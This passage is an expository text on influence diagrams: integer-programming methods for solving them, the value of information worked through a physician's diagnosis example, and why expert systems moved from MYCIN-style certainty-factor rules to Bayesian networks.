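Worst-case difficulty is a poor guide to how hard a typical diagram is to solve. Mauá and colleagues' exact algorithm builds strategies piece by piece and discards any partial strategy that another one dominates. In 2011, it solved randomly generated diagrams with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ strategies. *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search* (Khaled and Hansen, 2013) converts the diagram into a graph much smaller than the full decision tree, then searches that graph, skipping branches that cannot contain the best strategy.

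### Integer programming

Much recent work uses general-purpose optimization software to search for the best strategy. In 2022, Ahti Salo, Juho Andelmin and Fabricio Oliveira introduced Decision Programming, which rewrites an influence diagram as a mixed-integer linear program, a problem of maximizing a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. One set of variables records which alternative the strategy picks in each state of information. A second set has one variable per scenario, equal to 1 if the scenario is compatible with the strategy and 0 if not. The program maximizes the sum of probability × utility over the compatible scenarios. The method does not require the no-forgetting assumption and, unlike single policy updating, always finds the best strategy if it runs to completion.

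Because the number of scenarios grows so quickly, Terho and colleagues grouped the ones that look the same to the decision maker. The physician sees only S and chooses only T, so she needs four variables instead of 16, and the program becomes

maximize 1.771y₁ + 1.723y₂ + 3.059y₃ + 6.217y₄, with y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 and y₃ + y₄ ≤ 1

The coefficients are the four numbers from the calculation without divisions. Choosing y₁ and y₄ means treating only patients with the symptom.

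*Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams* (2019) gives an alternative formulation based on clusters, so the program's size depends on treewidth instead of the number of scenarios. Allowing fractions in place of whole numbers makes the program much easier to solve, but the answer may no longer be a real strategy. The paper proved that this relaxed version is guaranteed to give the right answer only for "soluble" diagrams, which Lauritzen and Nilsson had shown how to solve one decision at a time.

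Terho and colleagues compared the three formulations in January 2026, on 50 random versions of each problem, with a limit of one hour and 16 gigabytes of memory. The first problem is about inspecting and maintaining a turbine. It has two decisions and nine chance nodes, such as wear and sensor readings, which are really continuous and must be divided into levels. In the second, an oil company chooses which geological tests to buy before deciding whether to drill. The third is about restoring a polluted lake. The table shows the largest size at which each formulation solved all 50 versions, with the average time:

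| | Grouped scenarios | Junction trees | Original Decision Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine | 6 levels (1,111 s) | 3 levels (42 s) | 2 levels (6 s) |
| Oil | 7 tests (107 s) | 6 tests (804 s) | 6 tests (1,878 s) |
| Lake | 10 levels (1.7 s) | 8 levels (588 s) | 4 levels (392 s) |

With six levels, the turbine problem has about 90 million scenarios, which grouping reduces to about 70,000. Using fewer levels can lead to poor recommendations. But the new formulation still grows exponentially with the number of decisions and observed quantities, and it ran out of memory on a problem with eight oil tests.

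In the lake problem, the program maximized the average result in the worst 20% of cases, a measure called conditional value-at-risk, rather than expected utility. *Risk-averse decision strategies for influence diagrams using rooted junction trees* (2024) had already adapted the junction-tree formulation to risk-averse strategies. Integer programs can also include a budget or a cap on the probability of a disaster, which node-removal methods cannot easily handle. Someone who accepts the axioms behind expected utility would instead express risk aversion in the utility function, but many organizations have to meet fixed limits whatever their utilities are.

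No formulation was best on every kind of problem. Junction trees do very well when the same few nodes repeat in each period, as in a well-known problem about when to treat pigs for a disease. They also did better on a version of the oil problem where the company sees each test result before choosing the next test. The extra information arrows in that version greatly increase the number of possible policies. The junction-tree program's relaxed version gives tighter bounds on the best result, so the software can rule out more policies.

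## What information is worth

An extra information arrow can make a diagram much harder to solve, but it also lets the decision maker choose with more knowledge. The value of information is the rise in the best expected utility when an analyst adds the arrow and changes nothing else. In the physician's problem, the best expected utility is 7.988 with the arrow from the symptom S to the treatment decision T. Without the arrow, her best policy is to treat nobody, which gives 7.940. Seeing the symptom is therefore worth 0.048 on her ten-point scale.

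The value of perfect information is the value of learning a quantity exactly. Howard, who developed the idea in the 1960s, called it the value of clairvoyance. The physician imagines a clairvoyant who will truthfully tell her whether the patient has the pathological state P, and works out how much this would improve her decision. This improvement is an upper limit on the worth of any test whose result depends only on P. If the money, delay and discomfort a laboratory test involves outweigh that limit, she can reject the test without asking how accurate it is.

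### The physician's figures

| Known before treating | Best policy | Expected utility | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | treat nobody | 7.940 | – |
| S | treat patients with S | 7.988 | 0.048 |
| D | treat patients with D | 8.880 | 0.940 |
| P | treat patients with P | 9.280 | 1.340 |
| D and P | treat patients with either | 9.420 | 1.480 |

To get the figure for P, for example, she takes the better choice in each case and averages: 0.215 × 7.488 + 0.785 × 9.771 = 9.280.

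The symptom is decent evidence, since it raises the probability of P from 21.5% to 48.9%, but that is barely above the 47.6% at which treatment becomes worthwhile. For the 30.75% of patients who have the symptom, treating beats not treating by only 5.759 − 5.603 = 0.156. For the rest, knowing whether they have it doesn't change the decision.

Valued separately, knowing D and knowing P are worth a total of 2.28, but knowing both is worth only 1.48. Once she knows P, learning D changes her choice only for the 2% of patients who have the disease without the pathological state. Treating these patients scores 8, compared with 1 for not treating them, which adds 0.14. Once she knows D, observing the symptom is worth nothing. In a patient without D, the symptom raises the probability of P from 15% to 38%, which is still below the 60% she would need to treat.

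The graph alone sometimes shows which of two variables is more valuable to know. Poh and Horvitz (2013), in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, proved that if X separates Y from the value node, and the decision affects neither, then perfect information about X is worth at least as much as perfect information about Y. P separates S from the value node, so P is worth at least as much as S whatever probabilities the physician enters. The graph doesn't show whether D or P is worth more, because both have arrows into the value node.

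Information about a quantity can also lose its value over time. In an example in *Incremental computation of the value of perfect information in stepwise-decomposable influence diagrams* (2013), an oil company gains nothing from learning a site's seismic structure when it sets its sales policy, because, given what the company knows by then, the remaining profit doesn't depend on the structure.

### Why free information cannot hurt

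Let h stand for the unknown facts that affect utility, a for an alternative, and e for a possible result of an observation. If the decision maker picks a whenever she sees e, that result contributes

g(a, e) = Σₕ Pr(h) × Pr(e | h) × u(a, h)

to her expected utility. Without the observation, she has to pick the same alternative for every e. Call the best one a*. With the observation, she can pick separately for each e, and the best pick is at least as good as a*. Adding up over the results gives

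Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e) ≥ Σₑ g(a*, e) = maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e)

The left side is the expected utility of looking first, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. They are equal exactly when a* is still a best choice after every result, so information has value only if it might change what the physician does. Her four values of g are the numbers she got when she solved the diagram without divisions. Looking first gives 1.771 + 6.217 and choosing now gives 1.723 + 6.217, so the difference is 0.048.

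I. J. Good published this proof in 1967 to answer a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should use its chance of winning given all the evidence, if a different chance, given only some of the evidence, is also correct. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument back through Savage's 1954 book and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

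The proof depends on several assumptions, which Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that looking doesn't change the thing observed. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello breaks this assumption by lighting his only match to check that it is dry, which uses it up. Another is that the decision maker expects to update her beliefs by Bayes' theorem and then choose the best alternative. Someone who knows that bad news makes her panic may have reason to avoid it.

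The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good a sign it is. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take just an opaque box or also take a clear box containing $1,000. A good predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if the predictor expected the person to leave the clear one. Evidential decision theory recommends taking just the opaque box. Skyrms adds a free look inside the opaque box before the choice. Someone who follows the theory would take both boxes whatever she saw, and taking both is a sign that the opaque box is empty, so she declines to look.

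*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who will say only that a probability lies between 20% and 60%. The theorem also does not extend to games, where a player can be worse off with information if her rivals know she has it, because they may respond. An ordinary influence diagram has one decision maker with precise probabilities, so neither exception applies.

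### Utility and price

The physician's scores aren't in money, so the gain in expected utility is the natural measure for her. A company usually wants to know the most it should pay for information. Poh and Horvitz define this as the price that, subtracted from every outcome, makes buying the information as good as going without it. A decision maker who is neutral about risk can calculate that price from the gain in expected utility. For anyone else, the two measures can rank information differently.

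Ali Abbas and Gordon Hazen give an example in *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*. Two departments of a company share the utility function 1 − e^(−x/ρ), where x is money and ρ is the company's tolerance for risk. The first can do nothing or accept an even chance of winning or losing $1,000. The second can take a sure $1,000 or a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. Each could learn how its gamble will turn out. With ρ at $3,000, the results are:

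| | Gain in expected utility | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| First department | 0.142 | $459 |
| Second department | 0.123 | $623 |

If headquarters ranked the requests by gain in expected utility, it would fund the first department's research ahead of the second's, even though the second's is worth $164 more. Abbas and Hazen recommend reporting prices instead.

### Quantities that the decision affects

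The physician can ask a clairvoyant about D or P because her choice of treatment doesn't affect them. She can't ask whether the patient will recover before deciding whether to treat him, since the answer depends on what she decides.

With the diagram in canonical form, she can ask instead about the patient's type, such as "helped" or "hurt", which her decision cannot affect. If a drug cures half of patients and harms the other half, knowing the type raises the chance of recovery from 50% to 100%. If the drug does nothing, knowing the type is worthless.

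### One test at a time

A physician with many tests available can choose each one in light of the earlier results, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. In the 1960s, Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett built a program for diagnosing heart disease that avoided this problem with a myopic approximation. The program calculated the value of information for each test as if the physician had to act immediately afterwards. It recommended the test with the largest value after subtracting its cost, then repeated the calculation with the result. It stopped when no test was worth its cost. Pathfinder, an expert system for lymph-node diseases, later used the same method to choose which feature to examine next.

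Each step assumes that no more tests will follow, which is false because the program goes on to consider more. Suppose someone wins $100 for guessing correctly whether two fair coins match, and can look at either coin for $10. Seeing one coin leaves the chance of a match at 50%, so looking at either coin alone is worth nothing, and someone following the myopic rule would guess without looking. Seeing both coins guarantees a correct guess, which raises the expected winnings from $50 to $100 for a cost of $20.

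The same thing can happen with ordinary medical evidence. Suppose the physician has two tests for P instead of the symptom. The tests are independent given P, and each is positive in 70% of patients with P and 25% of those without. One positive result raises the probability of P to 43%, short of the 47.6% she needs, so neither test is worth anything alone. Two positive results raise it to 68%, and together the tests are worth 0.38. If each cost 0.10, a myopic program would recommend neither.

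Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) proposed a partial remedy in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, a 1991 paper. When no single test is worth its cost, their program ranks the tests by net value and checks the first two together, then the first three, and so on. If any group is worth its total cost, the program recommends the first test and starts again after seeing the result. With n tests, it examines at most n groups instead of every possible sequence.

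A large group of tests still has too many combinations of results to list, since 20 yes-or-no tests have more than a million. The program therefore gives each result a weight, the logarithm of how much more likely that result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If the tests are independent given the hypothesis, their weights add up, and the sum for a large group roughly follows a bell curve. The program needs only the probability that the sum will be high enough to justify treatment.

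This approach would find the physician's pair of tests but not the pair of coins. Heads on one coin is equally likely whether or not the coins match, so each coin has a weight of zero, and so does the sum. The coins are not independent given a match, and a program has to treat dependent observations like these as a single observation. Heckerman and colleagues allow for this when the dependent groups are known.

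It is less clear how much the myopic rule loses in practice. In 1968 Gorry found that it did not significantly reduce the accuracy of his heart disease program. Heckerman and colleagues noted in 1991 that little other work had examined the question.

### What would change the recommendation

A model can always include more detail, and an analyst needs some way to decide when to stop. Henrion and colleagues advise asking whether a further detail is likely to change the recommended decision, rather than whether it might be relevant. Analysts ask the same about the numbers already in the model. The physician can vary each of her five probabilities while holding the others fixed, and see how far it can move before "treat patients with the symptom" stops being the best policy:

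| Probability of | Her estimate | Policy stays best |
|---|---|---|
| D | 10% | from 9.3% to 52.6% |
| P in patients with D | 80% | above 71.4% |
| P in patients without D | 15% | from 13.7% to 73.5% |
| S in patients with P | 70% | above 66.4% |
| S in patients without P | 20% | below 21.1% |

D would have to be five times as common before she should treat patients without the symptom, so her advice not to treat them is robust. Small changes in the numbers could reverse her advice for patients with the symptom, and varying one number at a time understates this risk. If D had a probability of 9.6% and the symptom occurred in 21% of patients without P, each number would be inside its range, but together they would mean she should treat nobody.

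Even when a small change in a probability would reverse a recommendation, following the wrong recommendation may lose little. If the symptom really occurred in 22% of patients without P, treating patients with the symptom would lose only 0.041 compared with treating nobody. To decide whether to research a number further, the physician can calculate the value of learning it. If she thinks the 20% figure is equally likely to be 15% or 25%, finding out which would be worth 0.087, nearly twice as much as seeing the symptom. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (Shachter, 2013) classes the value of information as one of the most useful forms of sensitivity analysis.

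A related measure, the expected value of including uncertainty, is the gain from using probabilities instead of acting on a single best guess. With or without the symptom, a patient most likely has neither D nor P. A physician who acted on that guess would never treat anyone and would get 7.940, so including the uncertainty is worth 0.048, which is the whole value of the symptom. Resolving the uncertainty by learning both D and P would add another 1.432.

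For other decisions the order is reversed. Suppose a trip to the airport takes 40 or 80 minutes with equal probability, and missing the flight is as bad as losing five hours. A traveler who plans for the average leaves 60 minutes ahead, misses half her flights, and loses 210 minutes on average. If she allows for the uncertainty, she leaves 80 minutes ahead and loses only those 80 minutes. A perfect traffic forecast would cut the average to 60. Taking the uncertainty into account saves her 130 minutes, and eliminating it would save only 20 more.

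## Why expert systems moved from rules to diagrams

Gorry and Barnett's heart disease program belonged to a first generation of diagnostic programs that reasoned with Bayes' theorem. By the late 1970s, most builders of expert systems had switched to if-then rules. In the 1980s some researchers switched back after finding that the rules also relied on assumptions about probability, which were less plausible than those behind the earlier programs.

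### Early Bayesian diagnosis

Without simplification, diagnosis with Bayes' theorem needs an impractical number of probabilities. A patient may have any combination of n diseases, and each combination needs a prior probability and a conditional probability for every pattern of m findings. That makes 2ⁿ − 1 independent prior probabilities and 2ⁿ(2ᵐ − 1) conditional ones. With 10 diseases and 20 yes-or-no findings, the total is more than a billion.

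In 1959, Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed a model that assumes each patient has exactly one disease and that the findings are conditionally independent given that disease. With these assumptions, the same problem needs only 209 numbers. The model's Bayesian network has one node for the disease, with an arrow to each finding and no other arrows.

The model was crude, but it worked well. In 1974, F. T. de Dombal and colleagues reported that their program for acute abdominal pain averaged over 90% correct diagnoses. Expert physicians averaged between 65% and 80%, according to Henrion and colleagues.

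Yet enthusiasm faded in the early 1970s. Many of the programs were awkward to use and did not fit into a doctor's routine. Critics pointed out that the programs covered small domains, and expected errors to grow with the number of diseases and findings. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes one investigation in which a program became less accurate as it used more features. The investigators blamed the independence assumption.

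In the physician's problem, for example, seeing the symptom S raises the probability of the pathological state P from 21.5% to 48.9%. Suppose S always comes with a second symptom, as shivering might always come with a fever. The second symptom adds no information, but a program that treats the two as independent would count the evidence twice and raise the probability to 77%.

Some skeptics objected more broadly that probabilities were too far from the informal way doctors think. They expected this to make expert knowledge hard to encode and the program's advice hard to explain. Many also mistakenly believed that any Bayesian program had to assume a single disease and independent findings. Bayesian networks later disproved this, but in the early 1970s nobody had a practical alternative.

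### Rules with certainty factors

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. A laboratory usually takes 24 to 48 hours to identify the bacterium, and a patient may die if treatment waits that long. Lucas explains in *Expert Systems* that MYCIN used what was already known about the patient to suggest the likely organisms and suitable drugs.

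Its knowledge consisted of rules such as "if the organism is gram-positive and grows in clumps, then it is *Staphylococcus*". Each rule had a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how far the condition changes belief in the conclusion. A factor of 1 means that the condition proves the conclusion, −1 that it disproves it, and 0 that it makes no difference. If two rules with factors x and y bear on the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them as follows:

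| Signs of x and y | Combined factor |
|---|---|
| both positive | x + y − xy |
| both negative | x + y + xy |
| one of each | (x + y) / (1 − the smaller of \|x\| and \|y\|) |

When the conclusion of one rule was also the condition of another, MYCIN multiplied the two rules' certainty factors, or used 0 if the first was negative. PROSPECTOR, a program that helped geologists find mineral deposits, had a similar network of rules but measured their strength with quantities related to likelihood ratios. Experts also had to supply prior probabilities for PROSPECTOR, which MYCIN did not require.

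Rules were attractive because a builder could add or delete one without rewriting the others, and could keep the medical knowledge separate from the program that reasoned with it. MYCIN's developers removed its medical rules to create EMYCIN, an empty "shell" that other people could fill with rules about their own subject. The method was also fast and needed few numbers. Wise and Henrion (2013), in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, observed that most builders seemed to have chosen their method for practical reasons, such as how easily people can understand the conclusions. MYCIN also performed as well as specialists in its field, and its developers cited this in defense of certainty factors.

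The developers of MYCIN and PROSPECTOR intended their methods to approximate a probabilistic ideal that they considered out of reach.

### What a certainty factor assumes

Shortliffe and his colleague Bruce Buchanan originally defined a positive certainty factor as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes, and a negative one as the share of the existing belief that it removes. Taken literally, these definitions make the final probability depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 40%, and one finding has a factor of 0.7 and another −0.5. Applying the 0.7 first raises the probability to 82%, and the −0.5 then halves it to 41%. In the other order, the probability falls to 20% and then rises to 76%.

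MYCIN's combining formula avoids this problem, since it gives 0.4 in either order, but it does not follow from the definition. Heckerman (2013), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, a 1986 paper, therefore looked for a definition that fits the formula. It uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence E is with and without the hypothesis H:

λ = Pr(E | H) / Pr(E | not H)

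CF = (λ − 1) / λ if λ is at least 1, and CF = λ − 1 if λ is less than 1

In the physician's problem, the symptom has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5 for P, so its certainty factor is (3.5 − 1) / 3.5 = 0.71. A second, independent symptom of the same strength would raise the ratio to 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25 and the factor to (12.25 − 1) / 12.25 = 0.92. MYCIN's formula gives the same answer, 0.71 + 0.71 − 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.92. Combining certainty factors is therefore equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios, as in Bayes' theorem with independent evidence.

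Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the findings are conditionally independent given H and also given "not H". The early Bayesian programs assumed independence given each disease. Certainty factors also require independence given "not H", which generally doesn't follow when there are several diseases, because "not H" is then a mixture of all the others.

*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a paper from 1986 (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013), uses three urns to show that the right certainty factor for a rule can depend on earlier evidence. The first urn holds equal numbers of white and black balls, the second only white, and the third only black. Someone picks an urn at random and draws balls from it, putting each one back. If the first ball is black, the probability that this is the mixed urn stays at one third, so "black" has a certainty factor of 0. But if a white ball came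 first, it ruled out the all-black urn, so a black ball now proves that the urn is mixed, and the factor is 1. No fixed number is therefore right for the rule "if black, then mixed", even though the draws from any given urn are independent.

Researchers who had rejected the early Bayesian programs for their independence assumptions had therefore unknowingly adopted stronger ones. Other methods also relied on hidden assumptions of this kind. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (2014) identifies one in both MYCIN and INTERNIST-1, a program for internal medicine.

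MYCIN's formula for chains of rules is harder to reconcile with probability. The physician could write "if S then P" with a factor of 0.71 and "if P then D" with 0.81. For a patient with symptom S, the chain gives a factor of 0.58, which would raise the probability of disease D from 10% to 21%, close to the correct 19.5%. For a patient without the symptom, the chain gives 0 and leaves the probability at 10%, when it should fall to 5.8%. The physician would need to add a rule for patients without P.

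### Why uncertain rules are not modular

In logic, a rule holds whatever else is true. If two lines are parallel, they do not intersect, and no later discovery about the lines can change that, so a programmer can safely add or delete logical rules one at a time. Builders of expert systems expected the same of uncertain rules. Heckerman and Horvitz deny that uncertain rules are modular in meaning, though they accept that the rules are modular in syntax, because the program still runs after someone adds or deletes one.

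An uncertain conclusion, unlike a proven one, can always become more or less likely when new facts come in. So how much a piece of evidence should change someone's belief depends on what she already knows. A rule with a fixed certainty factor cannot represent this dependence.

Heckerman and colleagues give the example of a rule that peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, suggests appendicitis with a factor of 0.7. Suppose a doctor learns that a woman with signs of peritonitis also has vaginal bleeding. The bleeding suggests a ruptured ectopic pregnancy (one outside the womb), which can also cause peritonitis. This makes peritonitis more likely but appendicitis less likely, because the pregnancy would account for her symptoms. A program that applied the rule would raise the probability of both.

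This is explaining away, as with the cat and the cold. A builder could add a special rule for this case, but the rules would then contain instructions about how to reason as well as facts about medicine, and the builder would need another for each new pair of competing causes.

An influence diagram has a weaker kind of modularity that still holds under uncertainty. In an example that Heckerman and Horvitz adapted from Jin Kim and Judea Pearl, a neighbor phones Mr. Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. A burglary or an earthquake could have set it off, so the diagram has arrows from both causes to the alarm, and an arrow from the alarm to the phone call. Holmes then remembers that it is April 1 and that he played a trick on this neighbor a year ago. He adds a node for April Fools' Day with an arrow to the phone call, and has to revise only the probability table for the call, not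 the probabilities for burglaries, earthquakes or alarms.

Adding a node is less convenient than adding a rule without looking at the other rules, because the builder has to consider which other nodes the new one affects. But the builder can see from the arrows which tables to check.

### One-way reasoning and hidden priors

Diagnostic rules run from evidence to disease, but an expert usually finds it easier to judge how often a disease causes a symptom than how strongly the symptom suggests the disease. The first judgment is also more stable, because the second depends on what else could have caused the symptom. In the earlier example, a cold or an allergy attack always makes a person sneeze, whether or not a cat is nearby, but the cat changes how strongly sneezing suggests a cold. When 10% of people have an allergy attack, sneezing has a likelihood ratio of 10 for a cold, which corresponds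 to a certainty factor of 0.9. Near a cat, where 40% have an attack, the ratio falls to 2.5 and the factor to 0.6.

Rules that infer a disease from its symptoms are also hard to use in the other direction, to predict which symptoms a disease will cause. With an influence diagram, a program can switch direction by reversing the arrows.

A physician choosing a treatment needs to know how probable each disease is given the evidence. A certainty factor measures only how much the evidence changes belief, so MYCIN appeared to avoid prior probabilities. A factor of 0.71 raises the probability of P from 21.5% to 48.9%, just above the 47.6% at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If P occurred in only 1% of patients, the same factor would raise its probability to 3.4%, and treatment would be a mistake. When MYCIN recommended drugs, it used certainty factors as if they showed which infections were most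 probable. This was in effect an assumption that all infections were equally common, although diseases can differ in frequency by several orders of magnitude.

PROSPECTOR's explicit priors caused a different problem. Once the physician has given P a probability of 21.5%, and D a probability of 37.2% with P and 2.5% without it, D must have a probability of 10%. PROSPECTOR required experts to supply that number as well, and they often gave one that contradicted the rest. Its designers worked around the contradictions with an updating method that departed from Bayes' theorem. A Bayesian network avoids these contradictions because experts don't have to supply the redundant number.

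### Testing the methods

None of this proves that the errors matter in practice. MYCIN gave good advice, and in an early experiment its conclusions changed little when its developers made the certainty factors coarser. Many people concluded that the choice of method made no real difference.

Wise (2013), in *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, tested this in the 1980s with six methods: MYCIN's, a "two-sided" variant of it, PROSPECTOR's, fuzzy sets, PULS, and a simplified form of probability that assumes conditional independence. Wise built 36 small sets of rules that differed in features such as chain length and the correlation between findings, then ran each method on each set between 16 and 256 times with different combinations of strong and weak evidence.

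The standard was minimum cross-entropy updating, which changes the old probabilities as little as the new evidence allows. A method scored 1 for matching this standard exactly, 0 for doing no better than random guessing, and −1 for the largest possible error. MYCIN's average score on a rule set ranged from 0.517 to 0.998. The lowest score was 0.643 for conditional independence and 0.011 for two-sided MYCIN. The other three methods did no better than random guessing on at least some rule sets.

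MYCIN ignores a rule when its condition becomes less likely. To improve on this, Wise made a two-sided variant in which the conclusion becomes less likely too. But both versions respond to only one of several findings that a rule joins with "and". When the findings conflict, the two-sided version often overreacts in the wrong direction, whereas the original tends to stay where it was, which had hidden the error in how MYCIN handles "and".

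Wise also reanalyzed the data that MYCIN's developers had published and found that the system's degrees of belief changed only about 51% as much as they should have. Henrion and colleagues add that a quarter of the responses were in the wrong direction. They attribute MYCIN's success to its subject, in which such errors seldom changed which drugs it recommended. The methods generally agreed when the evidence was strong and consistent but differed when it was weak or conflicting, which is when a doctor most needs help. The standard was probabilistic, so the scores will not persuade anyone who rejects probability altogether. The test was still fair by the aims of MYCIN's developers, because they had presented their method as an approximation to probability.

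### Apple trees, motorcycles and generators

Wise's test compared methods of calculation on the same sets of rules. *An Experimental Comparison of Knowledge Engineering for Expert Systems* (Henrion and Cooley, 1987) compared two ways of building a whole system, one using rules and the other an influence diagram. Both systems modeled the diagnosis and treatment of root disorders in apple trees.

In the rule-based version, arrows ran from observations, such as a laboratory test for the fungus *Phytophthora*, to disorders and then to treatment. The rules recommended fungicide whenever the evidence for an infection was strong enough. In the influence diagram, the arrow ran from the infection to the test result. The diagram also had a node for other root disorders, which could explain some of the observations instead, and a value node that compared the cost of fungicide with the value of a healthy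 tree. The diagram took somewhat more effort to build, but covered more cases and more kinds of reasoning.

When a result from the rule-based version surprised the expert, the builders adjusted the rules until the system agreed with him as closely as possible. When the influence diagram showed that fungicide was barely worthwhile in a case where he would have expected a clear benefit, the analyst went through the reasoning with him, and he changed his mind. This anecdote about one expert doesn't show that the trees did better as a result.

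*A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (Kalagnanam and Henrion, 2013), a study from around 1990, measured the difference between the two approaches in minutes. Kalagnanam and Henrion asked motorcycle mechanics in what order they would check the possible causes of five engine problems to find the fault as quickly as possible. The mechanics also estimated how long each check takes and how likely each part is to be at fault.

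If exactly one part is faulty and every check is conclusive, the best order follows from a simple rule. Let c be the time a check takes and p the probability that the part is at fault. Take two neighboring checks, j and k. Doing j first saves the time for k whenever j is the faulty part, an average saving of p_j × c_k. Doing k first saves p_k × c_j. So j should come first if c_j / p_j is smaller than c_k / p_k, and the mechanic should always do the check with the lowest ratio of time to probability. For an engine that idles poorly, one mechanic's figures were:

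| Possible fault | Minutes to check | Probability | Ratio | Mechanic's order | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle speed setting | 15 | 0.263 | 57 | 1 | 2 |
| Clogged jet | 30 | 0.105 | 286 | 2 | 3 |
| Air leak | 15 | 0.526 | 29 | 3 | 1 |
| Excess fuel from pump | 30 | 0.105 | 286 | 4 | 4 |

One mechanic's order would take 50 minutes on average, and the best order 32. Over the five problems and two mechanics, the average saving was 14%. Henrion and colleagues later put it at about 20%, but the original figures support 14%. On some problems, the mechanics' order was already the best. The advantage held even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of up to 2.5.

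One mechanic accepted that the calculated order was better. The other rejected it because he preferred to follow the causal path through the engine. Kalagnanam and Henrion also raise the possibility that mechanics' habits serve a different goal, such as earning as much from each repair as the customer will tolerate, in which case the mechanics' orders would not be errors.

SRI International and the Canadian utility Ontario Hydro first developed GEMS, a system for diagnosing faults in electric generators, using rules with certainty factors. They ran into difficulties and converted it to a Bayesian network of about 1,000 nodes and 1,300 links. The developers had never worked with probabilistic methods, but they found the network a far more natural way to record what the experts knew about causes. The conversion was not a controlled test, and people often do better on a second attempt. Tests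 of rival methods in Pathfinder, an expert system for lymph-node diseases, also favored probability.

### Too many numbers?

Even with influence diagrams, experts still had to supply many numbers, often without data, which was an old objection to probability. But rule-based systems need numbers too, and most links in GEMS needed only one each. Sensitivity analysis often shows that a rough number is good enough. Holtzman and Breese (1985), in *Exact Reasoning About Uncertainty*, add that people using an influence diagram don't have to assume independence just to reduce how many numbers they need.

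Priors are a harder case, because subjective estimates of how common rare diseases are can be poor. But MYCIN instead treated all the diseases as equally common, and almost any physician can improve on that. Henrion and colleagues argue that every method of reasoning under uncertainty makes assumptions about priors and independence, and that explicit assumptions are better because people can question them.

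Exact probabilistic calculation is NP-hard in general, and some large medical networks needed approximate methods, so the charge of intractability was partly right. But by 1991 a program could make an exact diagnosis in a network of about 1,000 nodes in under five seconds. Chains of rules were fast partly because they left out dependencies that a correct calculation has to include.

### Explaining the advice

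Critics thought a calculation with hundreds of probabilities would be impossible to explain. One answer is to list each piece of evidence with its logarithmic weight, the same kind of weight that Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton's program added up for groups of tests. The philosopher Charles Peirce described such weights in 1878, and Alan Turing later rediscovered them. The Glasgow Dyspepsia system, a program for stomach complaints, showed doctors the weights for and against each diagnosis.

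With logarithms to base 10, the physician's ledger for P would be:

| | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting odds (21.5%) | −0.56 |
| Symptom present | +0.54 |
| Total (48.9%) | −0.02 |

Treatment becomes worthwhile at −0.04, so she can see at once that the symptom barely justifies it. A ledger works less well when findings depend on each other, because the weight of each one changes with the others.

Other researchers replaced the numbers with words such as "unlikely" or "almost certain". Users often like such wording but interpret the same phrase differently in different contexts. The program QXQ instead compared the probabilities and values of two choices' most important outcomes to explain why one choice was better. Programs based on Wellman's signs could trace whether each finding made a conclusion more or less likely.

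Henrion and Marek Druzdzel's method gave the user the most plausible stories behind the findings. For a patient with the symptom, the physician would see a 50% chance of neither D nor P, a 31% chance of only P, and an 18% chance of both. This may be the easiest explanation to follow, but leaving out the less likely stories can hide a rare and dangerous disease.

### Is the expert always right?

Builders of rule-based systems usually judged a program by how well it agreed with an expert. Decision analysts think experts are good at supplying separate pieces of knowledge but can make mistakes when working out what those pieces imply together. Doctors, for instance, often forget how rare a disease is when they interpret a symptom, and a program that imitates them well will make the same mistake.

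Some researchers defended certainty factors and fuzzy sets as better models of human thinking. Heckerman and colleagues knew of no psychological studies that supported this claim. Even if it were true, it would be a stronger reason to use these methods to simulate a doctor than to advise one.

The case for departing from an expert's judgment rests on the axioms of decision theory. One axiom is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. A person who instead preferred C to A would pay a little each time to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, and would end up with A again but less money. Holtzman and Breese cite a 1982 result by the statistician Dennis Lindley that methods such as fuzzy sets can also recommend actions that are certain to leave the decision maker worse off. They conclude that a program should state the principle behind its recommendations so that the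 user can decide whether to accept it.

The axioms guarantee only that the advice is consistent with what the expert said. If he left out an important cause or gave a badly wrong probability, his unaided judgment may be better than the program's advice. So when the two disagree, the analyst has to find out which is wrong, as happened with the apple trees.

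## Getting an expert's knowledge into a diagram

Recommendations drawn from a diagram can be no better than the expert's answers, which depend heavily on how the analyst questions him. In *Probabilistic Networks*, Kjærulff and Madsen (2013) describe two phases in which the analyst first works out the diagram's structure and then its numbers, repeating both as he refines the model.

Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, a paper from the 1980s, explains how he built a diagram for root disorders in apple trees with a plant pathologist who had advised orchard owners for ten years. It had about 30 variables, while decision analysts' diagrams at the time typically had fewer than eight.

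### Defining the quantities

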